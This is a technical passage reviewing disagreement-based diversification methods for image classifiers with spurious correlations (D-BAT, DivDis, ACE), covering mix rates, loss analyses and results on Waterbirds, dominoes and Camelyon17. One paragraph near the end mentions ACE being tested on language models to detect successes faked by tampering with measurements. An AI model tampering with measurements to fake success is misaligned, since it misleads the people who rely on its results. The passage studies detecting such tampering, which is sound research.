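Pagliardini and colleagues ran D-BAT on several datasets with two versions of U, one from the test distribution and a mismatched one from elsewhere. Two of the datasets consist of "dominoes", images with a handwritten 0 or 1 above a second picture, which is a coat or a dress in MNIST/Fashion and a car or a truck in MNIST/CIFAR. Both halves predict the label in the source data, but only the lower half does in the test data. The mismatched U keeps the digits but replaces the lower pictures with ones from other categories, such as frogs and cats instead of cars and trucks. For Camelyon17, the tissue-image dataset, the mismatched U comes from a hospital other than the test hospital.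 The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | D-BAT, U from the test distribution | D-BAT, U from elsewhere | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST/CIFAR dominoes | 50.0 ± 0.0 | 73.3 ± 1.2 | 58.0 ± 0.6 | 34% |
| MNIST/Fashion dominoes | 52.9 ± 0.1 | 94.8 ± 0.3 | 89.0 ± 0.6 | 86% |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3 ± 0.4 | 93.1 ± 0.3 | 88.8 ± 1.4 | 66% |

Domain detection could well explain the drop on the MNIST/CIFAR dominoes. A head could classify by the digit and reverse its answer whenever the lower half shows an animal. Telling a car from a frog is probably easier than telling a car from a truck, and Pagliardini and colleagues expect D-BAT to fail in such cases. The test images show only cars and trucks, so this head would classify them by the digit alone and score 50%, not far below the observed 58.0%. Coats and dresses are easier to tell apart than cars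 and trucks, and D-BAT kept most of its gain with those classes.

The small spread also suggests that every run learned a weak version of the car–truck distinction. If a third of the runs had found the distinction and the rest had learned nothing useful, the average could still have been 58.0%, but accuracy would have varied by about 11 points from run to run.

A simpler explanation, though, is that the second head may have had too little to learn from, which would also hurt most where the feature is hard. A truck below a digit that usually goes with cars encourages the network to distinguish the two vehicles, because a head that can tell them apart can disagree with the digit there and still fit the source data. A frog below a 0 provides little such encouragement. New digit–frog pictures could separate the two explanations, because a domain detector would contradict the first model on nearly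 all of them, while a head that had learned nothing new would mostly agree with it.

On Camelyon17, domain detection is an unlikely explanation. Each part of the dataset comes from different hospitals, so U differs from the source in whatever way the hospitals' images differ, even when U comes from the test hospital. But as noted earlier, a complete reversal there would be right only about 20% of the time. D-BAT's better model reached 93.1%, so it had not done this, perhaps because α was so small that a reversal would barely have lowered the loss. The 4.3-point gap between the two versions of U probably reflects the advantage of training on images from the test hospital.

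Two other comparisons are hard to interpret. On the colored digits, D-BAT scored 90.2% with matched and 90.1% with mismatched unlabeled data, but the mismatched run used five digit classes instead of ten. The mismatch may have lowered accuracy while the easier task raised it. On Office-Home, D-BAT trained on product photographs and clip art, with artworks as the mismatched U, and scored 51.7%, the same as ordinary training. Ordinary training doesn't use U, yet it scored 50.4% in one comparison and 51.7% in the other, so the noise here is larger than any effect of D-BAT.

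### Where the same behavior is useful

To warn about unfamiliar inputs, classifiers need to agree on familiar inputs and disagree on the rest. It doesn't matter which feature produces the disagreement. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection by Maximum Classifier Discrepancy* (2019) already used the difference between two classifiers this way, training them on labeled data and an unlabeled mixture of familiar and unfamiliar images. ERD, described above, has the same purpose. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* applies the idea to whole datasets. If two classifiers disagree more often on new data than on held-out familiar data, a user can calculate the probability that the true disagreement rate has risen, and act once that probability passes a threshold such as 80%.

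In *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection*, Anumasa, Shah and colleagues (2026) create the mark deliberately, by blurring some of the training images. They work with satellite images and spiking neural networks, which pass discrete pulses between units and can run on low-power hardware. Their Agree–Disagree Pseudo-Ensemble attaches five small heads to a frozen backbone. During training, each image has a 30% chance of being blurred. The objective is the cross-entropy on the clean images, which teaches every head their correct labels, minus 0.3 times the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the heads' predictions on the blurred images. This divergence measures how far each head's probabilities lie from the average over the heads, so subtracting it rewards disagreement.

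They chose blur after testing several corruptions on five independently trained networks. The entropy of the networks' combined prediction, a measure of uncertainty, rose from 0.076 on clean images to 0.752 under strong blur. Rotating the images by 90 degrees raised it only to 0.104. Random noise raised it to 0.650, but noise can badly distort the image, while blur keeps the main colors and rough layout.

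The heads were trained on EuroSAT, a set of land-use images, and then used to flag images from another collection, UCM. The table gives the AUROC in percent for two types of backbone. "Same heads" means three backbones with five heads each.

| Method | Spikformer | ResNet19 |
|---|---|---|
| Five complete networks | 94.84 | 91.84 |
| Same heads, cross-entropy only | 95.10 | 91.30 |
| Same heads, with disagreement on blurred images | 97.12 | 92.10 |

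The pseudo-ensemble uses about 38% fewer weights than five complete networks, and its accuracy on EuroSAT stays within 0.14 points of theirs. The UCM test images were not blurred, so the heads must have learned to detect more than blur. The method is weaker on unfamiliar images that resemble the EuroSAT classes. With a ResNet19 backbone and a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, it accepted 39.5% of these unfamiliar ones, compared with 31.2% for five complete networks.

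*Diversify and Conquer* addresses a harder version of the problem, in which the unlabeled data mix known and unknown classes without marking which is which. It trains ten heads on a shared backbone, using self-training and a mutual information loss. The labels keep the heads in agreement on known classes, but nothing constrains their predictions on unknown ones. The method therefore gives less weight to images on which the heads disagree when it trains the main classifier. It also stops the gradient of the diversity loss from reaching the backbone, because that gradient could harm predictions for the known classes.

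On CIFAR-100, with 50 known classes, 50 unknown classes and ten labeled images per known class, adding the mutual information loss raised open-set accuracy from 41.5% to 54.9%. Open-set accuracy is the average of the per-class accuracies, with all unknown inputs counted as one extra class. Accuracy on the known classes rose only from 60.4% to 61.3%. The heads became much better at flagging outliers, but the main classifier hardly improved until other components were added.

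The paper acknowledges that mutual information pushes predictions apart on both known and unknown classes, and that this is worse when there are few classes. On CIFAR-10, with six known classes and ten labels per class, the full method reached 71.5% open-set accuracy, below the 75.1% of a competing method, IOMatch.

As with ERD, neither method helps an engineer looking for a second feature. A high AUROC shows that the heads disagree on the right pictures, but it gives no evidence that any head's answers on those pictures follow a usable rule.

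### Matching the unlabeled data to the source

The most direct remedy is to collect U under the same conditions as the source data, with the same cameras and classes but different combinations of features. Pagliardini and colleagues call such combinations "counterfactual correlations" and expect D-BAT to learn varied features when U contains enough of them. Collecting U this way gives up unlabeled data from where the classifier will be used, which the Camelyon17 results suggest are valuable. It may also be impractical. If the usual conditions produce only cows on grass and camels on sand, someone has to stage the exceptions or paste animals onto other backgrounds, and pasting can leave artifacts that distinguish these images from the source data.

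Image processing can remove a known difference, such as color, from both datasets. But on the colored digits, converting the images to grayscale would also remove one of the two features the heads are supposed to separate.

The three-bit example suggests that an easier option is to add the mark to some of the source pictures. If labeled cows on grass also appear with grain, a head that reverses its answer on grainy pictures no longer fits the source data. In the example, this fixes the answers on six of the eight inputs and reduces the 16 optimal rules to four, all of which use the shape. Anumasa and colleagues do the opposite by keeping blurred images out of the cross-entropy. Adding the mark works only if someone has noticed it and can imitate it, and it trains the heads to ignore the mark even where it is informative about the task.

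### Making the two datasets indistinguishable

A more general approach, from domain adaptation, trains the network's internal features so that a separate classifier cannot use them to distinguish source pictures from those in U. A head that receives only these features cannot detect the domain either.

But giving the features the same distribution on U and the source would also remove the disagreement that the method needs. How often two heads disagree depends only on the distribution of the features they receive, so heads that agree on every source picture would also agree on all of U. The exceptions are one of the differences between U and the source, so features that hide every difference hide the exceptions too.

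Pagliardini and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the colored digits. A classifier that uses only color is already domain-agnostic, as is one that uses only shape, so domain-agnostic training could keep color and discard shape, but the heads together need both features. Similarly, in their crane example, a model that calls both the crane and the porcupine a crane is invariant but wrong. They object to a method by Saito and colleagues for the same reason they object to fixed encoders. The method trains shared features on the source data before making two heads disagree, and by then the features may have lost the more complex property.

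### Restricting the heads or weighting the pictures

Rosenfeld and Garg estimate an upper bound on a classifier's error on new data by training a second classifier, the "critic", to agree with the first on the source data and disagree with it as much as possible on the new data. If the critic could be any function, it could nearly always disagree on all the new data, and the bound would be useless. They therefore restrict the critic to linear functions of either the features or the outputs of a network trained on the source data. In their experiments, the bound almost always held and was still tight enough to be informative.

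In the three-bit example, this restriction removes the reversal rule. A linear head compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold, and no weights on color and mark alone can make it reverse the color when the mark is on. The answers on the two unlabeled inputs require the weight on shape to exceed the weight on color, and the answers on the two source inputs require the sum of those weights to be positive. The weight on shape must therefore be positive, so any linear head that reaches the optimum uses the shape.

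With photographs, the protection from a frozen backbone depends on its features. If the backbone already supplies a feature such as "grainy picture of grass", a linear head can use it to reverse its answers. A backbone trained only on clear pictures is unlikely to develop such a feature. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) reports that training on a single domain can even remove the features that identify that domain, while pretrained representations keep them. D-BAT lacks this protection because it trains the whole second network on U. However, a frozen, source-trained backbone may have lost the features that identify the animal as well as those that detect grain.

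*ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) adds an explicit domain classifier to Rosenfeld and Garg's method. Mishra and Liu point out that the critic has to both agree and disagree wherever the source and new datasets overlap. To avoid this, they train the classifier to tell source inputs from new ones and multiply the disagreement loss on each new input by the estimated probability that it is new.

With the same weights, D-BAT's loss would favor contradicting correct answers less strongly. Suppose U is an even mixture without grain, the two datasets are equally large, and the domain classifier is optimal. The classifier then gives the exceptions a probability of 1 of coming from U, and the usual pairings a probability of 1/3, because the usual pairings are twice as common in the source as in U. With these weights, the advantage of total reversal over the animal head falls from 0.76 to 0.25. Rounding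 the weights to 0 or 1 removes the usual pairings from the loss and eliminates the advantage.

Grain would undo this, because the domain classifier would use it to recognize every picture in U and give each one a weight of 1, which restores the original loss. This does little harm in an error bound, where a critic that disagrees too much only makes the estimate more conservative. When the goal is to learn a second feature, the weights help only if the domain classifier has to compare animals with backgrounds to tell the two datasets apart.

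## When the loss demands the wrong amount of disagreement

A second head that ignores grain and memorizes nothing can still have a higher loss than a meaningless one. Each disagreement loss is lowest at a particular rate of disagreement, but the rate at which two real concepts differ depends on which pictures are in the dataset.

Daniels and colleagues call that real rate the mix rate, which is the share of U on which two concepts give different answers. Benoit and colleagues use the spurious ratio, the share of points on which the unintended feature and the true label agree. For the background and the animal, the mix rate and the spurious ratio add up to 100%. The eight pictures have a mix rate of 50%. A U of only cows on sand and camels on grass has a mix rate of 100% and a spurious ratio of 0%.

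The table gives both losses for the animal head paired with the background head, when U is split evenly between cows and camels and between grass and sand. The heads are fully confident in the mutual information column but 90% confident in the agreement column, because full confidence would make most entries there infinite.

| Mix rate | Mutual information loss | Agreement loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.37 | 1.56 |
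| 25% | 0.13 | 1.34 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.96 |
| 75% | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.20 |

At a mix rate of 100%, the animal head has the worst possible mutual information loss and the best possible agreement loss at this confidence. At 50%, its mutual information loss is the best possible.

Coin-flip labels on a hundred pictures average 0.005 under mutual information and 0.96 under the agreement loss. At a mix rate of 10%, both losses are therefore lower for typical coin flips than for the correct animal labeling. For mutual information, this holds whenever the mix rate is outside roughly 40% to 60%, because the animal labeling then scores above 0.019 and about 95% of coin-flip labelings score below it.

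Source training changes this, but differently for mix rates below and above 50%. Take 80 pictures with a mix rate of 25%, so that 30 of the 40 grass pictures and 10 of the 40 sand pictures show cows. A head that keeps its source answers calls at least 30 grass pictures and at most 10 sand pictures "cow". Mutual information falls as those two numbers approach each other, and the closest they can get is 30 and 10, which the animal labeling gives. Its loss of 0.13 is the lowest possible for any labeling that keeps the source answers.

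If the numbers are reversed, so that the mix rate is 75%, the source answers fix only 20 of the 80 pictures. The head can then reach exact independence by splitting the other 60 arbitrarily. All C(60, 20) ≈ 4.2 × 10¹⁵ ways of doing so give a lower loss than the animal labeling. Too many exceptions are therefore the more serious problem for DivDis. Too few are a problem for D-BAT, because the agreement loss then pushes the head away from the source answers on most of U.

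### Rotating a line

In the rotating-line test by Pagliardini and colleagues, disagreement led to the correct vertical line and mutual information led to the diagonal, but the test covers only a spurious ratio of 0.

Benoit and colleagues use the same geometry but extend U step by step into the source quadrants, which raises the spurious ratio r from 0 to 0.5. Their Proposition 1 gives the second line each method finds when the first line is horizontal.

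For the sequential version of DivDis, the angle follows from a short calculation. Let β be the angle between the two lines, at least 45°. On the mismatched points, the second line disagrees with the first on a share 1 − (cot β)/2, and on the other points the two agree. Mismatched points make up 1 − r of U, and independence requires disagreement on half of U, so

(1 − r) · (1 − (cot β)/2) = ½, which gives cot β = (1 − 2r)/(1 − r)

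The table shows the results in theory. The accuracies are for test points spread evenly over all four quadrants and follow from the angles.

| Spurious ratio of U | DivDis-Seq: angle | DivDis-Seq: accuracy | D-BAT: second classifier | D-BAT: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45° | 75% | the vertical line, which is correct | 100% |
| 0.25 | 56° | 83% | the opposite of the first | 50% |
| 0.5 | 90° | 100% | the opposite of the first | 50% |

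Benoit and colleagues then trained linear classifiers on 500 labeled and 5,000 unlabeled points and saw the same pattern, except that D-BAT's line turned gradually as the ratio rose instead of jumping. Ordinary DivDis, which trains both heads together, recovered both features at a ratio of 0.5 but missed the correct feature at a ratio of 0.

### Two infinite losses

Benoit and colleagues conclude that the opposite classifier wins at 0.5 whatever the weight α, but this holds only if the source loss has an upper limit, as a count of errors does. Their reason is that a single fully confident agreement on U has an infinite loss. Cross-entropy is also infinite for a fully confident wrong answer, and the opposite classifier gives one on every source point. With cross-entropy as the source loss, both candidates therefore have an infinite total loss, and the comparison doesn't select either.

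With finite confidence, whether the conclusion holds depends on α and on r, the share of U made up of usual pairings. The earlier calculation of how α affects the second head assumed r = 0.5. In general, the head gives the correct label a probability of q = 1/(1 + αr) on usual pairings and on similar source pictures. Its answers on the source data become wrong when q falls below one half, which happens when α is greater than 1/r. This threshold is 2 at r = 0.5 and 4 at r = 0.25.

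This threshold separates the two groups' experiments. In their image tests, Benoit and colleagues set α to 5 to study the diversity term when training fully optimizes it. At r = 0.5, the formula then gives q ≈ 29%. Pagliardini and colleagues never set α above 1, so their q is at least 67%.

The original derivation of D-BAT also avoids the problem, because it requires the second model to fit the source data. The weighted sum only approximates that requirement. Among straight lines that meet the requirement, the vertical line disagrees most at every spurious ratio below 1. The weighted sum, rather than maximal disagreement itself, therefore causes the failure at 0.5. In a large network, though, the requirement would still allow memorization and domain detection.

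The conflict with the source data occurs in practice. When Benoit and colleagues replaced the straight lines with a small three-layer network, D-BAT misclassified training points at ratios of 0.25 and 0.5, while DivDis-Seq fitted the source data at every ratio they tried.

### Accuracy at different ratios

Benoit and colleagues repeated the comparison on the dominoes with cars and trucks. They varied how often the unlabeled images paired digit and vehicle as the source data does, and measured accuracy on balanced test images.

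D-BAT did best at a spurious ratio of 0 and DivDis at 0.5. At other ratios, a method lost up to 30 percentage points. Both had to approach chance as the ratio approached 1, because U then contains no exceptions. The trend was similar on the dominoes with coats and dresses.

Tuning the weight didn't remove the pattern. Benoit and colleagues chose the best α separately for each ratio, using labeled balanced images, and D-BAT still did best at a ratio of 0 and DivDis at 0.5. Larger weights generally gave better accuracy, so the threshold above can't be the whole explanation. A small α protects the source answers, but it probably also leaves too little pressure to learn a feature as hard as the difference between a car and a truck.

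A spurious ratio of 0.5 doesn't always make D-BAT fail, though. In Pagliardini and colleagues' dominoes datasets, the digit in the test images was random, so the matched U had a spurious ratio of about 0.5. D-BAT still made large gains on both versions of the dataset.

The effect was also much smaller on celebrity photographs, where the task is to classify hair color and the unintended feature is gender. The table gives average test accuracy in percent.

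| Method | Spurious ratio 0 | Spurious ratio 0.5 | Spurious ratio 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-BAT | 84.6 ± 0.3 | 82.8 ± 0.2 | 74.6 ± 0.6 |
| DivDis-Seq | 84.8 ± 0.2 | 86.1 ± 0.1 | 73.2 ± 0.4 |

Each method does best where the theory predicts, but moving between 0 and 0.5 changes accuracy by less than two points, and the two methods perform equally well at 0. Most of the gain comes from having some exceptions rather than none.

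### Unequal classes move the best ratio

A result from Daniels and colleagues may explain why DivDis-Seq did so well at a ratio of 0. They ask when the true pair of concepts reaches the lowest possible value of a disagreement loss, a property they call proper scoring. For D-BAT, the answer is only when the mix rate is 100%. For DivDis, the mix rate must equal

r* = p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of U that the two concepts put in the same class, such as "cow". If either concept splits U evenly, r* is 50%. Otherwise it can be almost anything.

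The source data for the celebrity photographs contain blond women and dark-haired men. In the version that Daniels and colleagues use, one kind of exception is 49 times as common as the other, presumably because blond men are rare. Adding exceptions also changes the class proportions, and r* changes with them.

| Actual mix rate | Mix rate at which mutual information is zero |
|---|---|
| 10% | 40% |
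| 25% | 46% |
| 50% | 59% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 100% | 96% |

At a mix rate of 100%, the true concepts are exact opposites, yet their mutual information is only about 0.10 instead of 0.69. Nearly every picture has the same pair of answers, so knowing one answer adds little information about the other. If the photographs in Benoit and colleagues' test had similar proportions, DivDis-Seq's loss penalized the correct pair only slightly at a spurious ratio of 0.

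DivDis's gains on Waterbirds are evidence about its best case, because the dataset happens to suit it. According to Pagliardini and colleagues, each kind of bird in the validation and test sets appears on land half the time and on water the other half. The mix rate is therefore 50%, and because the backgrounds are evenly split, r* is also 50%.

An engineer can't count on such a match. In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman describe unlabeled tank photographs in which the link with brightness was weaker than in the labeled ones. This is probably common, and a weaker link doesn't determine the mix rate.

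### A minimum amount of disagreement

ACE, the method of Daniels and colleagues, replaces the fixed rate with a lower bound that the experimenter sets. It trains two heads together on a shared backbone. Besides the usual source loss, it has a disagreement term, which for two classes takes this form in their proofs:

E[ m₀₁ · −(ln p₁(0) + ln p₂(1)) + m₁₀ · −(ln p₁(1) + ln p₂(0)) ]

E is the average over the N unlabeled pictures, and p₁(0) is the probability that the first head gives to class 0. The factors m₀₁ and m₁₀ are each 1 for some pictures and 0 for the rest.

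Let class 0 be "camel" and class 1 be "cow". For every picture, ACE calculates p₁(0) · p₂(1), the probability that the first head predicts "camel" and the second "cow". It sets m₀₁ to 1 for the k₀₁ pictures with the highest values, where k₀₁ is N times the lower bound for this pattern of disagreement, rounded down. ACE then uses ordinary cross-entropy on those pictures to train the first head to predict "camel" and the second to predict "cow". It does the same for the reverse pattern.

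Disagreement under this loss is selective because pictures outside the top k contribute nothing, so the heads may agree or disagree on them. The disagreement is confident because cross-entropy reaches zero only when both heads give their assigned labels probability 1. If both heads are 90% confident in opposite answers on a selected picture, the loss for that picture is −2 ln 0.9 ≈ 0.21. It rises to 0.80 if the second head is undecided, and to 2.41 if the second head copies the first at 90% confidence.

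With a bound of 50%, the background and animal heads can reach zero loss on the eight pictures, because the four exceptions are half of them. They can also reach zero when U contains only exceptions. The same bound therefore allows the correct pair of heads in both cases where DivDis and D-BAT conflict. Daniels and colleagues prove the general result that ACE is a proper scoring rule if and only if the bound for each pattern is no higher than the true share of U with that pattern.

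The bounds can also reflect prior knowledge. Someone who knows that exceptions occur in only one direction can drop the other half of the loss. When U is unbalanced, a single bound can cover both patterns together. For the celebrity photographs, splitting a 10% bound evenly would require 5% of U to be of the rare kind, but at a mix rate of 50% only 1% of U is. Separate bounds worked better on Daniels and colleagues' balanced datasets, and a combined bound worked better on their unbalanced ones.

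### Which pictures to disagree on

A proper scoring rule guarantees only that the correct pair is among those with the lowest loss. Daniels and colleagues note that the other minimizers may be arbitrarily far from the truth, and that ordinary training without a disagreement term is also trivially proper.

ACE has many degenerate solutions. If the background head is fixed and fully confident, and a combined bound requires disagreement on k of n pictures, any k pictures will do, so there are C(n, k) ways to meet the bound exactly. For eight pictures and a bound of 50%, there are 70, the same number as for mutual information. For a hundred pictures, there are about 1.7 × 10¹³ with a bound of 10% and 1.0 × 10²⁹ with a bound of 50%. Disagreeing on more than k pictures also gives zero loss, so the opposite of the background head is still a minimizer, although ACE doesn't favor it as D-BAT does.

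The table compares the losses on the eight pictures. ACE's bounds are split evenly between the two patterns. The last column counts only labelings that also give the correct answer on the four usual pairings.

| Loss | Labelings with the lowest loss | The same, with the usual pairings correct |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 70 | 1 |
| Agreement | 1 | 1 |
| ACE, bound of 50% | 121 | 1 |
| ACE, bound of 25% | 225 | 9 |

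By this count, ACE rules out less than DivDis or D-BAT. But it changes the ranking, because no arbitrary labeling can have a lower loss than the animal labeling if the bound is low enough. The head that splits each near-identical pair still has zero loss, as it does under mutual information.

The choice among these labelings depends on which pictures enter the top k early in training. Suppose both heads are 99% sure of "cow" for a cow on grass. The probability that they disagree in a given pattern is then about 0.01. If the second head is only 60% sure of the background's answer for a camel on grass, that probability is about 0.40, so ACE selects the exception. Training then makes the heads disagree more confidently on that picture. This is the intended behavior, and it depends on the network being less certain about exceptions.

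If both heads are equally certain about every picture, small random differences decide which pictures rank highest, and ACE trains on those instead. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of self-training can be unstable and reinforce wrong predictions. Their schedule raises the bound from zero in equal steps over the epochs, which gives the heads time to develop differences before ACE has to select many pictures.

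A low bound also reduces the pressure towards domain detection but doesn't remove it. Once the heads disagree on enough exceptions to meet the bound, disagreeing on grainy pictures too doesn't lower their loss, whereas it would still lower D-BAT's. But if a tenth of U has grain, spread evenly over the four kinds of picture, a head can meet a 10% bound by reversing the background head's answers on those pictures alone. The loss then doesn't require it to learn anything about animals.

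### A bound that is too low or too high

A bound below the true mix rate keeps the correct pair optimal but does less to steer the heads toward it. Suppose a hundred pictures include 50 exceptions, 25 of each kind, and the bound is 10%, split evenly. A head that gets all the usual pairings right then has to classify at least five exceptions of each kind by the animal. About 1.1 × 10¹⁵ labelings meet this requirement, and most of them label the remaining exceptions arbitrarily. With a bound of 50%, only the animal labeling qualifies.

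A bound above the true mix rate forces the heads to disagree on pictures where they should agree. If only ten of the hundred pictures are exceptions and the bound is 50%, ACE has to select 40 usual pairings as well and give one of the heads a wrong label on each. The correct pair of heads, at 90% confidence, has an average loss of 0.98, compared with 0.11 for heads that disagree on 50 arbitrary pictures. D-BAT has the same fault, but in ACE it is limited to the 40 excess pictures.

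Even a correct bound is risky when the loss is computed on batches. In their image experiments, Daniels and colleagues drew 64 unlabeled pictures at a time. With a true mix rate of 10% and an equal combined bound, ACE selects six pictures from every batch. About 37% of batches contain fewer than six exceptions, and in those ACE must select at least one usual pairing. With a bound of 5%, ACE selects three pictures, and only about 4% of batches contain fewer than three exceptions. The proof treats U as one set, so this problem does not arise there.

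Labeling a random sample of U gives a direct estimate of the mix rate. If the first head classifies by background, the mix rate is its error rate on U. With a hundred labels, the estimate's standard error is at most five percentage points. Benoit and colleagues suggest using such an estimate to combine the DivDis and D-BAT losses in suitable proportions, or collecting unlabeled data with a chosen ratio. Without labels for U, Daniels and colleagues look for the highest bound that doesn't sharply raise the validation loss.

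### ACE's results

Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six datasets with a complete correlation, at mix rates from 10% to 100%, and ran each setting three times. They tested bounds of 10% and 50%. ACE did better than DivDis and D-BAT when the bound held and was fairly close to the true mix rate. The gradual schedule helped substantially when the bound was 50% and the true rate was well below that, which fits the calculation above. It helped only a little when the bound was 10%.

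They also tested the original Waterbirds data, where the correlation is incomplete. The table gives test accuracy in percent. "Ordinary" is a classifier without a disagreement loss, and the number after ACE is its bound.

| Method | Birds, average | Backgrounds, average | Birds, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.7 ± 2.9 | 63.1 ± 2.9 | 51.1 ± 10.2 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 ± 19.4 | 68.7 ± 1.5 | 33.1 ± 23.4 |
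| DivDis | 91.0 ± 3.2 | 72.9 ± 1.3 | 67.7 ± 8.1 |
| ACE, 10% | 88.9 ± 1.3 | 74.0 ± 3.6 | 53.9 ± 12.8 |
| ACE, 50% | 92.8 ± 0.4 | 90.7 ± 1.1 | 70.9 ± 2.3 |

The clearest result is in the backgrounds column. With a bound of 50%, ACE learned both concepts well, while DivDis learned the birds but only a rough version of the backgrounds. Daniels and colleagues also describe ACE's worst-group accuracy as substantially higher than DivDis's, but the 3.2-point difference is smaller than the 8.1-point spread for DivDis.

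The two ACE rows show the downside of a low bound. The true mix rate is 50%, but with a bound of 10%, worst-group accuracy is hardly better than with ordinary training.

D-BAT's row probably understates how well the method can perform. Daniels and colleagues gave its disagreement term a weight of 0.15 and trained for five epochs. Pagliardini and colleagues used a weight 1,500 times smaller and trained for 300 epochs on the same dataset, and D-BAT reached an average of 88.7%.

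Another experiment suggests that the first head is part of the problem. When Daniels and colleagues gave one head the bird labels and the other the background labels for the source pictures, D-BAT's average accuracy on birds rose from 60.2% to 89.6%. They attribute the gain to the first head learning a purer concept of background, which disagreed with the bird concept on more of U. When the correlation in the source data is incomplete, a head trained only on bird labels can mix the two features. Even with background labels, D-BAT was still weak on the hardest group, reaching only 50.3%, compared with 75.6% for ACE with a bound of 50%.

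In an early test on language models, ACE had to distinguish real successes from ones faked by tampering with the measurements. Without using the untrusted measurements, it came within one point of AUROC of the best specialized method on one benchmark and trailed it on another.

Daniels and colleagues name two fundamental limitations. The first is that ACE is sensitive to the bound. Their method for choosing the bound takes many training runs and relies on a cutoff they set knowing the test results. The second limitation is that heads may disagree based on unrelated features while still doing well on the source data. They suggest penalizing differences between the features of source and unlabeled pictures, but as discussed earlier, this can also hide the exceptions.

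### Related work on disagreement losses

*Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) extends D-BAT's approach to work without a separate unlabeled set U, so the engineer doesn't have to collect one with a suitable mix rate. But when the animal and background are completely correlated, the labeled data contain no exceptions, so disagreement on those data can't separate the two.

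*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) examines a different weakness. Training can't directly maximize the number of points on which two classifiers disagree, because that count doesn't change smoothly with the weights, so methods use a smooth surrogate instead. A surrogate is inconsistent if a classifier can minimize it without maximizing the actual disagreement. The paper shows that the disagreement cross-entropy, which spreads predictions over the remaining classes, is inconsistent. It places D-BAT in the same family of methods, but the result does not carry over to D-BAT, which uses a different loss. A consistent surrogate would help training reach the most disagreement possible, which is useful only when the real concepts disagree that much.

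## What architecture, pretraining and the number of heads decide

A well-chosen U only partly explains why these methods find real features. Even on the eight pictures, which suit DivDis perfectly, the animal labeling is only one of 70 labelings with zero mutual information, so the rest of the explanation must come from inductive bias.

Benoit and colleagues prove that, without such help, heads can disagree widely and still be no more accurate than guessing. For n unlabeled pictures and two classes, they construct 2n − 1 such heads that all fit the source data, with any two agreeing on at most half of U. The proof uses a Hadamard code, a set of 2n lists of n answers in which any two lists differ in at least half their places. Flipping the answers at the same places in every list preserves those differences, so the right flips turn one list into the true labeling. The other 2n − 1 lists are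 the heads' predictions, and each matches the true labels on at most half of U.

For the eight pictures, that makes 15 heads. One such set contains the background head and its opposite, both constant heads, two heads that label pictures by whether the animal and background match, the opposite of the animal head, and eight heads that split every near-identical pair. These heads are diverse, but none is more accurate than chance. However, the proof assumes a network that can produce every labeling, and it shows only that useless sets exist, not that training finds them.

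### Orderly labels that are still wrong

Benoit and colleagues also checked whether trained heads resemble arbitrary splits. They took the labels that a head gives to the source data and U, trained two networks on those labels from different random starts, and measured how often they agreed on new pictures. This "agreement score" is high when the labels follow a pattern that the network learns easily, and low when the labels are random, because random labels give the two networks no common rule to apply to new pictures.

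The table gives the scores for networks that started from random weights. The CIFAR-10 task divides the ten classes into two groups of five, and an unrelated labeling predicts the groups perfectly in the source data. Accuracy is in percent, and for Waterbirds it is worst-group accuracy.

| Labels | CIFAR-10: agreement score | CIFAR-10: accuracy | Waterbirds: agreement score | Waterbirds: accuracy |
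|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | 0.83 | 100 | 0.84 | 100 |
| true on the source data, random elsewhere | 0.63 | 50 | 0.55 | 50 |
| from D-BAT | 0.82 | 60.1 | 0.89 | 25.3 |
| from DivDis | 0.81 | 57.3 | 0.91 | 28.9 |

The heads' labels are about as orderly as the true ones on CIFAR-10 and more orderly on Waterbirds, so the heads clearly did not learn arbitrary splits. But the labels are mostly the wrong ones. The evenly mixed U in the CIFAR-10 task puts D-BAT at a disadvantage but is the best case for DivDis, which did no better. Fully connected networks and vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, gave similar results, with scores of 0.85 to 0.90 and accuracies below 60%.

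Inductive bias therefore explains why the degenerate solutions counted earlier rarely occur, but not why the methods sometimes find the intended feature. Pretraining seems to explain that. When Benoit and colleagues repeated the Waterbirds test with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, the agreement scores hardly changed, at 0.86 for both methods, but worst-group accuracy rose to 59.1% for D-BAT and 81.3% for DivDis.

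### Ten starting points

Benoit and colleagues ran both methods with ten combinations of architecture and pretraining to see how much the choice of network matters. All the pretraining used ImageNet, with labels for the "supervised" networks and images alone for the "self-supervised" ones. The robust network also learned from labels, but with training that makes it resist small, deliberate changes to an image. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-CC and average accuracy on Office-Home, in percent.

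| Network | Waterbirds-CC: ordinary | D-BAT | DivDis | Office-Home: ordinary | D-BAT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no pretraining | 8.6 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 10.4 | 9.5 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-50, self-supervised (SwAV) | 7.0 | 22.6 | 20.4 | 20.6 | 21.3 | 23.1 |
| ResNet-50, self-supervised (SimCLRv2) | 9.2 | 15.4 | 22.5 | 43.9 | 46.1 | 39.6 |
| ResNet-50, self-supervised (MoCo-v2) | 35.6 | 36.1 | 49.4 | 25.2 | 27.1 | 28.3 |
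| ResNet-50, robust | 20.9 | 49.7 | 47.1 | 53.6 | 55.5 | 51.4 |
| ResNet-50, supervised | 30.1 | 67.7 | 70.5 | 58.3 | 58.2 | 55.9 |
| Transformer, no pretraining | 13.5 | 8.6 | 7.8 | 5.1 | 8.1 | 9.4 |
| Transformer, self-supervised (MAE) | 11.9 | 55.5 | 38.9 | 61.2 | 61.9 | 47.9 |
| Transformer, self-supervised (DINO) | 9.2 | 47.6 | 11.2 | 55.5 | 61.6 | 10.3 |
| Transformer, supervised | 33.1 | 57.2 | 22.7 | 75.9 | 79.2 | 70.7 |

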